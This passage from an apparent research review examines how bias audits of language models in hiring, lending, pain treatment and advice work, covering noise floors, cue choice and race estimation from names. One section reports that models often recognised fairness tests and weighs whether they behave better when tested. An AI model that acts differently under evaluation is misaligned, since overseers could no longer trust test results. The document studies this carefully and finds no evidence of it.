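Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. They used the same names as Lukk and twelve AgentFairBench profiles for each field. Before collecting the data, they planned 36 comparisons between groups. Chance alone would usually make one or two of these look significant, so they used a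 stricter threshold for significance, and none of the 36 met it.

In hiring, the models rated Black-named applicants slightly higher, by 0.047 points, about half the 0.09 that Lukk found. They shortlisted 56 percent of applicants, and the racial gap in that rate was 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

How much this result shows depends on how small a difference the test can detect, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably detect one of 0.10, which is larger than the effect in dispute. After collecting many more hiring rankings, they ruled out a penalty as large as 0.067 places in hiring, but they could not rule it out in lending or triage. Their rankings also allowed ties, unlike earlier side-by-side tests, and part of Lukk's reversal may come from forcing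 models to rank one equal claimant above another.

A candidate's position in the list affected the rankings about as much as race or gender did. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Bhetwal and colleagues had found a far stronger preference for the first name listed, but they tested small models that had to choose between two names with no other information. If a tester always lists the White candidate first, an effect of position will look like an effect of race.

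Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. In the part of their test with reworded instructions, applications with Black names were rated 0.32 points lower, largely because those names happened to be on weaker applications. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

### How much answers vary when nothing changes

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The *noise floor* is how much its answers vary when a tester repeats the prompt unchanged. A difference between its answers for two names means little until the tester knows the noise floor.

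Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, measured the noise floor for models that recommend painkillers, meaning how often a model's decision changes when the name stays the same. They gave a small model, Ministral-3 14B, the same case under the same name twice, and its decision on whether to recommend a strong opioid changed 16.0 percent of the time. When they replaced a White man's name with a name from another group, it changed 18.9 percent of the time. The difference is about three percentage points, so the 18.9 percent figure alone would overstate how often the decision depends on who the patient is.

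Testers can also remove some of the noise by running both names with the same *seed*, a number that fixes the random choices a program makes. When Young and Matthews did this, the decision changed only 8.6 percent of the time. This doesn't work for every model, because some providers ignore the seed.

The noise floor is easy to misuse when a test has more than two groups. AgentFairBench gives every profile six names, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders, and measures the spread between the highest and lowest of the six scores. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues divided this spread by the difference between two runs of the same prompt. They got a ratio of about 2.4 and took it for a substantial disparity. They later realized that a model that ignored names would have produced nearly the same ratio.

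The reason is that six random numbers spread out more than two. If someone rolls six dice, the highest and lowest will usually be further apart than two dice are. For noise that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected spreads are

two draws: 1.128σ

six draws: 2.534σ

and 2.534 / 1.128 is 2.25. Suppose a model's scores for the same applicant vary with a standard deviation of 3 points out of 100. Two runs will then differ by 3.4 points on average, while the highest and lowest of six will differ by 7.6, even if all six have the same name. This accounts for almost all of the original 2.4.

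The same happens with yes-or-no decisions. If a model says yes 10 percent of the time at random, two answers will disagree in 18 percent of cases, but six answers will include a disagreement in 47 percent. The table shows the factor by which a tester overstates the result when comparing several groups with a two-run noise floor.

| Groups compared | Scores | Decisions with 10% "yes" |
|---|---|---|
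| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 3.62 |

The remedy is to compare six scores with six scores. Morla and colleagues repeated each prompt to measure the noise, then calculated how far apart six scores would lie if the names had no effect. Of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt, 32 appeared to exceed the noise floor under the faulty comparison and 10 under the corrected one. In those 10, the model gave almost identical answers every time, so the ratio is unreliable because it is calculated by dividing by a number close to zero.

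Even a correct comparison of spreads can miss a small but consistent bias. If a model always takes one point off the same group, the loss may be indistinguishable from noise for any single applicant but still add up over many. To look for this, Morla and colleagues shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled groups' average scores differed as much as the real ones. Four of the 34 combinations in their main analysis showed a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. All four were in hiring, three with Anthropic's Sonnet and Fable models and one with Llama 3.1 8B.

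In all four, White men's names had the lowest average score, 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. One of the four, Sonnet, also had a gap in advancement rates large enough for US regulators to treat as a warning sign. It advanced 50.0 percent of applicants with White men's names and 64.6 percent of those with Black women's names. The first rate is 77 percent of the second, below the regulators' 80 percent threshold.

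The evidence that an effect exists is stronger than the evidence for its direction. The shuffling test shows that the group labels matter but not which group differs from the others, and with five names per group, one unusual name could shift a group's average. Two other combinations came close to significance. One also put White men last, while the other put Black men last by a wider margin than any of the four. When Morla and colleagues added twelve new hiring profiles, White men's names again came last overall, which makes the pattern more credible but not certain.

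### Pain treatment

In medicine, it is clearer which bias to expect. US doctors give Black and Hispanic patients less pain treatment than White patients, and a model trained on what doctors write could learn to do the same. In their larger study, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. The models assessed six cases that the researchers had prepared, and most configurations also assessed 50 written by a clinician. The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or gave a name that suggested them. The researchers compared each group's results with those for White men on the same case.

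None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For the 50 clinician-written cases, Young and Matthews also showed that differences in the models' ratings of pain severity were negligible. In 237 of 238 comparisons, they ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

They were less certain about opioids. In 9 of 238 comparisons they couldn't rule out a difference of ten percentage points in how often a model offered the drug, and in an earlier, smaller study they couldn't rule out differences of about twenty points. A few comparisons were statistically significant within a single model. All of these favoured Black patients and came from prompts that stated the patient's race.

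The choice of model mattered much more. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the configuration.

### Even treatment or a weak test

Recent models may treat names more evenly than older ones did. Gao, Vohra and Young and their colleagues ran very different tests, and all found small gaps or none in the newest models. Two of the teams showed that they would have detected larger gaps. But a test can also find no gap because it could not have revealed one.

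In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in the case. Two of their four models copied that number every time, whatever the patient's name. The identical ratings were therefore no evidence that the models were fair, and the researchers removed the patient's rating from the case. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, found a similar problem in AI tools for screening résumés. Several of the eight tools tested seemed relatively unbiased but could not tell relevant work experience from irrelevant experience. A tool that gives everyone about the same score will pass a name-swap test, and so would one that scored applicants at random, if the tester ran it enough times.

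This objection is weak against the main studies of 2026. In Young and Matthews' clinician-written cases, at least 79 percent of the variation in pain scores came from differences between the cases, so the models were responding to the medical facts. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the models never ranked candidates of different quality as equal.

The possibility that models recognize the test is harder to dismiss. An AI system that detects a check for racial bias may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models requests they had received earlier and asked what each had been for. When the four candidates were identical except for racially distinctive names, the models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. They also ranked all four candidates as equal every time.

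That doesn't prove the models were hiding a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran also gave them candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and the models again declared a tie every time and called the request a fairness test just as often. Candidates with identical qualifications should tie, so these comparisons can't show whether a model is fair or just cautious.

For this reason the researchers relied on rankings in which the candidates also differed in quality, which hid the racial comparison. When the models described the purpose of these rankings in their own words, they called them fairness tests only 2 percent of the time. When they chose from a list of possible purposes, the figure was 70 percent, but it was 74 percent for similar rankings with no racial comparison, so the list itself probably suggested the answer. The hidden comparisons showed no racial gap either. This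 is good evidence that the hiring result doesn't depend on the models recognizing the test, although a model may not report everything it detects.

The tests' lack of realism is a more serious problem. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with the usual test, in which a model reads a résumé and decides whether to interview the candidate. When they told the models not to discriminate, the gaps between groups were close to zero. They then added text that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

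With Meta's text, Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's text caused the gaps, but the gaps remained after they deleted those passages.

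The effects were also hard to predict. The racial gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but it came back when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The explanations didn't help to find the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either one.

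Karvonen and Marks also used a separate set of texts to find patterns of activity inside four of the models that differed between Black and White applicants, or between men and women. When they set those patterns to a neutral midpoint, the gaps fell below 2.5 points. This suggests that the gaps came from the models' representations of applicants' race or gender, rather than from incidental features such as the spelling or length of their names. The experiment can't separate the effects of race and class, since names that signal one often signal the other.

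When short prompts show little difference between names, even treatment is now a better-supported explanation than a weak test, at least in hiring. The gaps in recent models are mostly small and more often favour Black applicants and women than White applicants and men. The résumé experiment found the opposite racial pattern among employers. But neither Gao and colleagues nor Vohra and Ravikiran gave their models a description of a company's culture or a strict limit on how many people to accept. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested also looked fair until the prompt included both a name and a careers page.

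## Whether names, dialect and stated identity give the same verdict

If a name-swap test measures how a model treats Black people, a test that signals race in another way should give the same result. A tester could state the user's race, for example, or write the user's question in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. If the results differ, at least one of the tests is wrong. Matching results support the construct validity of names but don't prove it, because the tests may share a fault.

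Research on dialect had already given reason to expect the verdicts to differ. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models similar content in African American English and standard American English, and asked about the writers. The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in invented criminal cases. When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the newer models described them mostly favourably, so a test that only stated race would have missed the bias.

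### Four signals on the same questions

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, made the comparison on a much larger scale. They began with 501 questions of the kind people ask chatbots and varied the wording, jobs and cities to get 14,440. The user asks whether to see a doctor about certain symptoms, what salary to request for a job offer, or whether a situation such as unpaid overtime is illegal. The model had to answer with "yes", "no" or a number. None of the right answers depends on the user's race or gender, so the researchers could treat any gap between groups as bias.

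They signalled the user's group in four ways:

- A name. A line before the question, written like an entry in the chatbot's memory, gave the user's name as Tyrone, for instance. The names came from three published lists, with 50 names for each combination of race (Black or White) and gender.
- A label. The same kind of line described the user as "a Black male" or in one of 22 other ways.
- A past conversation. The question followed an earlier exchange between a chatbot and an American of known race and gender, on a topic such as desks for small apartments.
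- Dialect. "I have been bruising easily for 12 hours" became "I been bruizin' easy for 12 hours".

This produced 14.8 million prompts. Names account for about 8.7 million and past conversations for 5.8 million, while dialect accounts for only 14,440, one for each question. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and the much larger GPT-5.2 answered the prompts.

### Why name lists agree so closely

Tonneau and colleagues first asked whether different cues for the same group change a model's answers in the same way. For each question and cue, they computed

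shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without any cue

They then correlated the shifts that two cues caused across all the questions. A correlation near 1 means the two cues raise and lower the answers to the same questions.

| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two name lists, same race | 0.99 |
| Two collections of past conversations, same race | 0.92 |
| Names and labels, same race | 0.84 |
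| Past conversations and other cues, same race | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other cues, Black users | 0.49 |
| Black names and White names | 0.99 |
| Black labels and White labels | 0.89 |

The agreement between name lists looks like strong support for names, especially as the lists have few names in common. One has Laquanda and Shameka among its Black women, another has Minnie and Mattie. But Black names agree with White names just as closely. The reason is that each shift has two parts:

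shift = effect of adding a line about the user + effect of the user's group

Black and White names share the first part. If that part varies much more across questions than the second, the correlation will be close to 1 even if race makes no difference. The correlation of 0.99 therefore suggests that a tester can swap one name list for another, but it can't show that any list measures the model's response to race.

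The low correlation for dialect is also hard to interpret. Names and labels both add a line to the question, so their shifts share any effect of the added line. Dialect rewrites the question instead, so its shifts lack that effect. They are also noisier, because each question had only one dialect version, whereas the researchers could average over 100 Black names from each list. This noise by itself lowers the correlation.

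The form of the cue mattered more than the group it signaled. In a smaller rerun, GPT-5.2's average salary advice ranged from about $82,000 to $94,000 across seven cues and a version with no cue. In the main test, its advice to Black and White users under the same cue never differed by more than 1.8 percent, or roughly $1,600.

### When the cue changes the verdict

Both groups get the added line, so its effect largely cancels out when a tester compares Black and White names. For a fairness test, it matters more whether the *gap* between groups depends on the cue. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users. A ratio of 0.95 means that Black users got "yes" 5 percent less often, or salary advice that was 5 percent lower. The table shows the lowest and highest ratios across cues, and how many cues gave a verdict other than the most common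 one.

| Advice | Model | Lowest and highest ratio | Cues that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | GPT-5.2 | 0.993 to 1.077 | 5 of 8 |
| Health | Llama 3.1 | 0.983 to 1.025 | 1 of 8 |
| Health | OLMo 2 | 1.001 to 1.075 | 0 of 8 |
| Legal | GPT-5.2 | 0.959 to 1.024 | 3 of 7 |
| Legal | Llama 3.1 | 0.950 to 1.000 | 1 of 8 |
| Legal | OLMo 2 | 0.984 to 1.063 | 5 of 8 |
| Salary | GPT-5.2 | 0.999 to 1.018 | 3 of 8 |
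| Salary | Llama 3.1 | 0.994 to 1.015 | 1 of 8 |
| Salary | OLMo 2 | 0.920 to 1.006 | 4 of 8 |

In eight of the nine rows, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured White users, with 95 percent confidence intervals that did not overlap. Such reversals also occurred in eight of nine cases for gender.

Many of the reversals are small, however. With so many prompts, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. The lowest and highest ratios both lie at least 1 percent from equality in only three of the nine rows, and in only two for gender. In Llama's legal advice, the highest ratio rounds to 1.000, so the ratios range from a 5 percent disadvantage to practically none.

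Tonneau and colleagues then estimated how often a tester who used a single cue would reach a different verdict from most of the other cues. The estimate was 32.4 percent for race and 22.6 percent for gender. They describe this as getting the direction of the gap wrong, which is a little too strong, because a cue also counted as disagreeing if it showed no gap where most cues showed one, or the reverse.

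Names rarely disagreed with the cues' most common verdict on race and never did on gender, whereas dialect disagreed in six of the nine race comparisons and past conversations in five. This is weaker evidence for names than it seems, because three of the eight cues were name lists, which behave almost identically, so names did much to set the standard they were judged against. In two of the rows, only three cues supported the most common verdict. The disagreement rates stayed the same when the researchers gave more weight to more precise estimates, but names had also supplied most of the data.

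Tests that used names usually found little or no average gap between Black and White users, while tests that used race labels or dialect often found one. The small gaps in recent name-swap tests may therefore be accurate but still be a poor guide to how the same models treat people who state their race or write in African American English.

### Whether the models connected the cue with race

Tonneau and colleagues also gave the models the same prompts and asked for the user's race. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the prompt contained a Black cue.

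| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names, depending on the list | 4.7% to 11.2% | 0% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Past conversations | 0.1% to 1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

Llama answered "White" for nearly all the other names. On Elder and Hayes's list, for example, it answered "Black" for 4.9 percent of the Black names and about 1.7 percent of the White names.

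These results seem to contradict the AgentFairBench probe, in which models recovered the intended race every time, but the two tests presented names differently. Morla and colleagues showed the models a full name alone, whereas Tonneau and colleagues gave only a first name, inside a question about symptoms, pay or the law. A first name is a weaker signal of race without a surname such as "Washington" or "Jefferson", and some of the first names Tonneau and colleagues used, such as Elijah, Percy and Patience, were already weak signals. The list that included Jamarcus and Laquanda had the highest recognition rates.

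The instructions may also have lowered the rates. They listed "linguistic patterns, cultural references, health concerns, phrasing" and implied background as cues to use, but did not mention names. The only options were "Black", "White" and "Unknown". The models were to choose "Unknown" only if the text had no meaningful signal and, when in doubt, to choose the more plausible answer given language patterns in the US population. Since most Americans are White, a model that followed this literally would often answer "White" for a name it associated with Black people.

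The AgentFairBench result is therefore good evidence that models can infer race from a distinctive full name when asked. The lower figures show that they often don't report race when a first name is a small part of a longer text. Either result may differ from what a model infers when nobody has asked about race.

If models connect names with race less reliably than labels, tests that use labels should tend to find larger effects, and some do. Young and Matthews found only a few significant differences in pain treatment, all from prompts that stated the patient's race. Kitahara and Yamaguchi stated candidates' race to six small models acting as recruiters. When job advertisements used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", the models gave non-White candidates much lower scores, and in a further experiment Kitahara and Yamaguchi identified the stated label as the main cause. But a label also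 draws more attention to race than a name does. A model might respond differently to any explicit mention of race, for instance more cautiously, so a larger effect doesn't make the label the better measure.

In Tonneau and colleagues' data, the race a model inferred predicted its answers better than the race the researchers tried to signal. GPT-5.2 recommended $1,239 more to users it inferred were Black than to users it inferred were White, compared with a difference of $238 by intended race. But the model probably inferred "Black" mostly in response to labels, so part of the $1,239 may come from other differences between labels and names.

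### How wording changes the answer

A cue can also affect a model's answers even if the model doesn't infer race from it. OLMo never answered "Black" for a question in African American English, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. The salaries it suggested were 8 percent lower for these questions than for the same questions in standard English.

Tonneau and colleagues measured differences in wording with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs to follow a text. Questions without a cue averaged about grade 6. Adding a name raised this by a little over one grade, only because it added a line, and adding a past conversation raised it by about five. African American English lowered it by about two-thirds of a grade, although the formula may not suit a dialect it was not designed for.

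The grade predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, but not always in the same direction. For each additional grade, GPT-5.2 recommended $254 less and OLMo $400 more. This can help explain why two cues for the same group push a model in opposite directions, but only partly, because past conversations also made the prompts four to seven times longer and much more polite. In a follow-up, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) found that the topic of an earlier conversation was also an important influence on the advice.

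Dialect can affect results through inferred race as well as wording. When Tonneau and colleagues analysed only the questions in African American English, inferred race made a significant difference in three of the six combinations where they could estimate its effect.

### What dialect can stand for

Dialect is an imperfect proxy for race because some Black Americans don't speak African American English and some people who speak it aren't Black. Many speakers also write differently at work than with friends. A result for dialect therefore applies most directly to people who write to the model in that dialect, and a Black user who writes in standard English might never encounter the same treatment.

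Name and dialect tests also use different comparison groups. A name-swap test compares a Black name with a White one, but a dialect test usually compares African American English with standard English, which people of every race write. The dialect test therefore can't fully separate a reaction to Black speakers from a reaction to nonstandard English. Bui and colleagues (2025) found that language models discriminate against speakers of German dialects, so bias against a dialect doesn't require an association with Black people. Tonneau and colleagues considered using a dialect associated with White speakers as the comparison, but that would have introduced differences of region or class.

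The translations also limit how far the result applies. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote them under instructions to be as literal as possible. A native speaker checked all 546 phrases the researchers had used to build the questions and corrected only two. Literal translation keeps the content the same, which a fair comparison needs, but it may not match how people write to chatbots in African American English.

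Later work supports Hofmann and colleagues' broader point that dialect can reveal differences that don't appear with other cues, but those differences don't always disadvantage users of African American English. OLMo recommended lower salaries to these users but answered "yes" to their health and legal questions 4 to 8 percent more often. Weeber and colleagues (2026) didn't test dialect, but they covered more models, tasks and attributes than Tonneau and colleagues did. They too found that conclusions about how models adapt to users depend on the cue.

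Whether names or dialect are the better cue depends on the system being tested. Job applicants nearly always give their names and seldom write a résumé in dialect, so names suit a test of screening software. Chatbot users often write informally and may never mention their name, so dialect may be the more realistic cue for testing a chatbot.

### Stated gender and gendered names

For gender, stated labels and names sometimes give the same verdict. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) reports two experiments on salary advice. The first stated the candidate's gender. Recommendations averaged $2,408 higher for men, and the gap favoured men in all six combinations of occupation and age. The second used only names, in 80,000 requests, and all four models again recommended higher salaries for men.

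The size of the gap varied much more between models, from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations, so the average depends heavily on how much weight each model gets. Tonneau and colleagues found that even the direction was less consistent. In salary advice, all three of their models favoured men under some cues and women under others, although no gap was larger than 2.4 percent.

*Automating inequality?*, a Bocconi University study of AI-written résumés published in *PNAS* in November 2026, also found that the cue can matter. Elass (2024) had registered the basic design in advance in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. The researchers would tell a model that the job seeker was a woman or a man, or leave gender out. In the main experiment, six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. Stated gender and gendered names did not always produce the same pattern, according to Bot Mutiny's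 *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). This is a reason to check both cues, but the news site gives no figures for how far they differ.

In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School explains that the models penalized whichever gender was the minority in an occupation, although the average gender gap in screening scores was close to zero. Where fewer than 10 percent of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower. A name and a gender label could likewise both show an average gap of zero but give different results for engineers and nurses, so testers need to compare them within each occupation.

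The study also found that a classifier could identify a résumé's assigned gender 81 percent of the time even after the researchers removed direct references to gender, according to Bot Mutiny. If a tester puts a man's name on a résumé that a model wrote for a woman, the wording still suggests a woman, so the test may underestimate how differently the screening model treats men and women whose résumés match their names.

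## Estimating the race of real people from their names

Name-swap tests measure how a system treats invented people, not what happened to real ones, and they work only on systems that take names as input. Pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for large employers, had applicants play online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. Its models used only data on how each person played, so a name-swap test would have found no gap even if the results for real applicants were very unequal.

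Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the company's records of 4.2 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022. Across all jobs combined, the models recommended 52.5 percent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 percent of those from White applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 90 percent of the rate for White applicants, which is above the 80 percent threshold that US regulators use.

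The result changed when the researchers looked at each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6 percent fell below the threshold by more than chance would explain, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for them as often as they recommended applicants from the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have passed the screening.

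Bommasani and colleagues relied entirely on the race that applicants reported, and had no names to infer it from. About 60 percent of applicants had no race on record, and the analysis left out positions where fewer than 30 people had reported theirs. The researchers therefore expect that they undercounted the people affected. The gaps they measured could also be too large or too small if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't.

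### The case for an estimate

Many organisations have little or no data on race. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) explains that US lenders are not allowed to collect race for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Health insurers lack it for most of their members, partly because members fear discrimination if they reveal it. Unless someone estimates race in such cases, nobody can tell from the records whether a lender is unfairly refusing Black borrowers.

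An imperfect estimate of race can reveal harm that would otherwise stay hidden. The US tax authority, for example, doesn't collect taxpayers' race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) estimated it from names and addresses to see who benefits from the mortgage interest deduction. It found that far fewer Black and Hispanic taxpayers claimed the deduction than White and Asian taxpayers, and that differences in home ownership didn't fully explain the gap.

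Estimates of this kind don't require publishing, or even settling on, a label for each person. Gök and Macmillan (2026), in *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities*, inferred the gender and country of origin, though not the race, of 535,456 researchers from their names, but released only totals for 1,848 research communities. They accept that asking people would be more valid, but it wasn't feasible on that scale. They also left out uncertain guesses, which removed 11 percent of the researchers from the gender figures and 8 percent from the origin figures. The ethical objections to guessing anyone's identity remain, but a total does less harm to a misclassified researcher than a public label would.

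### How BISG works

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the standard method in the United States, starts from the racial mix of people with a given surname and adjusts it for where the person lives. The formula is

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / total

where P(place | race) is the share of a racial group's members who live in that place, and the total is the sum of the same product over all the groups. The US Census Bureau publishes the figures for both surnames and places.

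Suppose that half of the people with a certain surname are Black, 45 percent are White and 5 percent belong to other groups. A woman with this surname lives in an area that is home to 0.01 percent of Black Americans and 0.002 percent of other Americans.

| Group | Share of people with the surname | Share of the group living in the area | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50% | 0.01% | 0.0050% | 83.3% |
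| White | 45% | 0.002% | 0.0009% | 15.0% |
| Other | 5% | 0.002% | 0.0001% | 1.7% |

Her surname alone gives a 50 percent probability that she is Black. Her address raises it to 83 percent because Black Americans are five times as likely as others to live in that area.

The calculation assumes that surname and place are independent within each group. In the example, this means that Black people with this surname are as likely to live in the area as other Black people. The assumption often fails for broad groups. McCartan and colleagues point out that an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States, because the census category "Asian" combines people of Indian, Chinese, Korean and other origins. BISG also depends on the census, which undercounts minorities and goes out of date as people move. A company's applicants may also have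 a different racial mix from the country as a whole.

McCartan and colleagues tested BISG on a million voters in North Carolina, where nearly all voters report their race when they register. The group to which BISG gave the highest probability was correct for 76.2 percent of voters when BISG used their county and 79.6 percent when it used their census block, the smallest census area. About 71 percent of voters in the full file are White, so a program that labelled everyone White would be right almost as often.

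BISG's probabilities are more useful than its best guesses. In *lBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) compared the two on a million Florida voters. Assigning each voter to the most likely group overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2 points. Averaging the probabilities instead understated both shares, but the White share by only 1.4 points and the Black share by only 0.8. Probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often the guess is right, so that about 83 of every 100 people with an 83 percent probability of being Black are in fact Black. Calibration was noticeably worse for Asian and Hispanic voters than for Black and White ones.

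### First names and language models

The Census Bureau's 2010 surname table includes only names with at least 100 bearers, which cover about 90 percent of the population. For everyone else, BISG estimates race from address alone. A married woman's surname may also reflect her husband's background more than her own.

First names can fill some of these gaps. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) lists the racial mix of 4,250 first names, calculated from about 2.7 million names on mortgage applications. People with these names make up about 86 percent of the US population. Voicu (2018) added first names to the BISG calculation, creating a method known as BIFSG. It assumes that within a racial group, a person's first name is unrelated to their surname and where they live.

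First names help least in identifying Black Americans. Tzioumis checked the list against 20,000 mortgage applicants and found that most of the Black applicants had first names whose bearers were less than 20 percent Black. This fits Gaddis's finding that most Black children in New York had names that were at least as common among the children of White mothers. Chasalow and colleagues used a newer census table to estimate the share of each racial group registered as Democrats in each county of Florida and North Carolina. Adding first names to BISG reduced the error for five of the eight combinations of state and group, but not for Black voters in either state.

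Large language models can also guess race from a name, without a lookup table. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) gave six models the names of 10,000 Florida voters, 2,500 from each of four racial groups, and asked for one label per voter. The table shows how often three of the models and BISG matched the voters' self-reported race.

| Information provided | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o | GLM-4.7-Flash | BISG |
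|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name and county | 83.8% | 78.5% | 62.3% | – |
| Surname and county | 76.0% | 69.9% | 58.0% | 68.2% |
| Surname only | 69.7% | 64.7% | 59.0% | – |

Gemini beat BISG by almost 16 points, but about half of this advantage came from first names, which BISG didn't have. The improvement was largest for Black voters, of whom Gemini identified 81.7 percent and BISG 48.8 percent. GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, did worse than BISG when it had the full name and county, but slightly better, at 70.7 percent, with the full name alone.

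The sample also put BISG at a disadvantage, because BISG's probabilities reflect a country where most people are White and only a quarter of these voters were. When Dasanaike used a sample of local officials that was about 65 percent White, Gemini was right 90.4 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent for BISG. That smaller difference is a better estimate of how much accuracy an auditor would gain by using Gemini instead of BISG on a typical American population.

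A language model can also classify people by name in countries without census tables of names, but its accuracy depends on how much names differ between groups. In Lebanon, where voter records give religious sect, Gemini correctly classified 97.4 percent of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 12.2 percent of Roman Catholics. Random guessing among the seven sects would have been right about 14 percent of the time. In India, Gemini correctly sorted 129 of 130 members of parliament into Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, two officially recognised disadvantaged groups. But these are public figures, so the model's training data may have included information about them. When sorting village leaders and landowners into four caste categories, it was right 57 percent of the time in Rajasthan and 74 percent in Bihar, where many surnames indicate a caste.

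These models return a label with no indication of how sure they are, and an auditor who wants to measure a disparity needs calibrated probabilities. Chasalow and colleagues developed a way to get them from a language model's knowledge of names:

1. A language model lists about 1,000 surnames for each group.
2. A second program learns what the surnames on each list have in common and scores every surname in the data, including those on no list.
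3. The program sorts surnames with similar scores into clusters, of which there were 7,500 for Florida.
4. It compares where each cluster is common with where each racial group lives, and works out how common the cluster is within each group.
5. It combines that figure with the person's address, as BISG does.

The comparison with geography corrects mistakes in the lists. For example, "Lee" was on the list of Asian surnames, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. If names like Lee are common in areas where few Asian Americans live, the program learns not to treat them as strong evidence that someone is Asian.

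The new method nearly matched BISG in identifying White voters in both states and Hispanic voters in Florida, but was worse at identifying Black and Asian voters. Only 17 percent of Floridians with surnames on its Asian list were Asian, compared with 64 percent for a list drawn from the census. Even so, when the researchers estimated Democratic registration by county, the typical error for any group was at most 1.6 percentage points larger than with BISG, and for some groups it was smaller. This result is promising for countries that have local population figures but no table of surnames by group.

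### Why good probabilities can give a wrong gap

Suppose a lender wants to know whether it approves Black and White applicants at different rates, but has only a calibrated probability of race for each applicant. It could use *thresholding*, which assigns a person to a racial group if their probability of belonging to it is above a cut-off, and then compare the groups' approval rates. Or it could use *weighting*, which counts each person partly in every group, so someone with an 83 percent probability of being Black counts as 0.83 of a Black applicant.

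Weighting can hide a gap completely, even though it looks like the more careful choice. Suppose applicants who share a surname and live in the same area are split equally between two groups, and a lender approves 60 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other. Each applicant has a 50 percent probability of belonging to each group, which is perfectly calibrated. Weighting therefore counts every applicant as half a member of each group and estimates a 70 percent approval rate for both, so the estimated gap is zero even though the true gap is 20 points.

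Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, derived the size of this error. Let *A* be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, let *Y* be 1 for an approved application and 0 for a rejected one, and let *Z* be the proxy, such as a surname and address. Let p(Z) be the probability that someone with that proxy belongs to the group. Then

true approval rate = E[A × Y] / P(A = 1)

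weighted estimate = E[p(Z) × Y] / P(A = 1)

where E means the average over all applicants and P(A = 1) is the group's share of them. The estimate replaces actual membership with its probability. By the definition of covariance, among people with the same proxy,

E[A × Y | Z] = p(Z) × E[Y | Z] + Cov(A, Y | Z)

The weighted estimate includes the first term on the right but leaves out the covariance. Averaging over all applicants and dividing by the group's share gives

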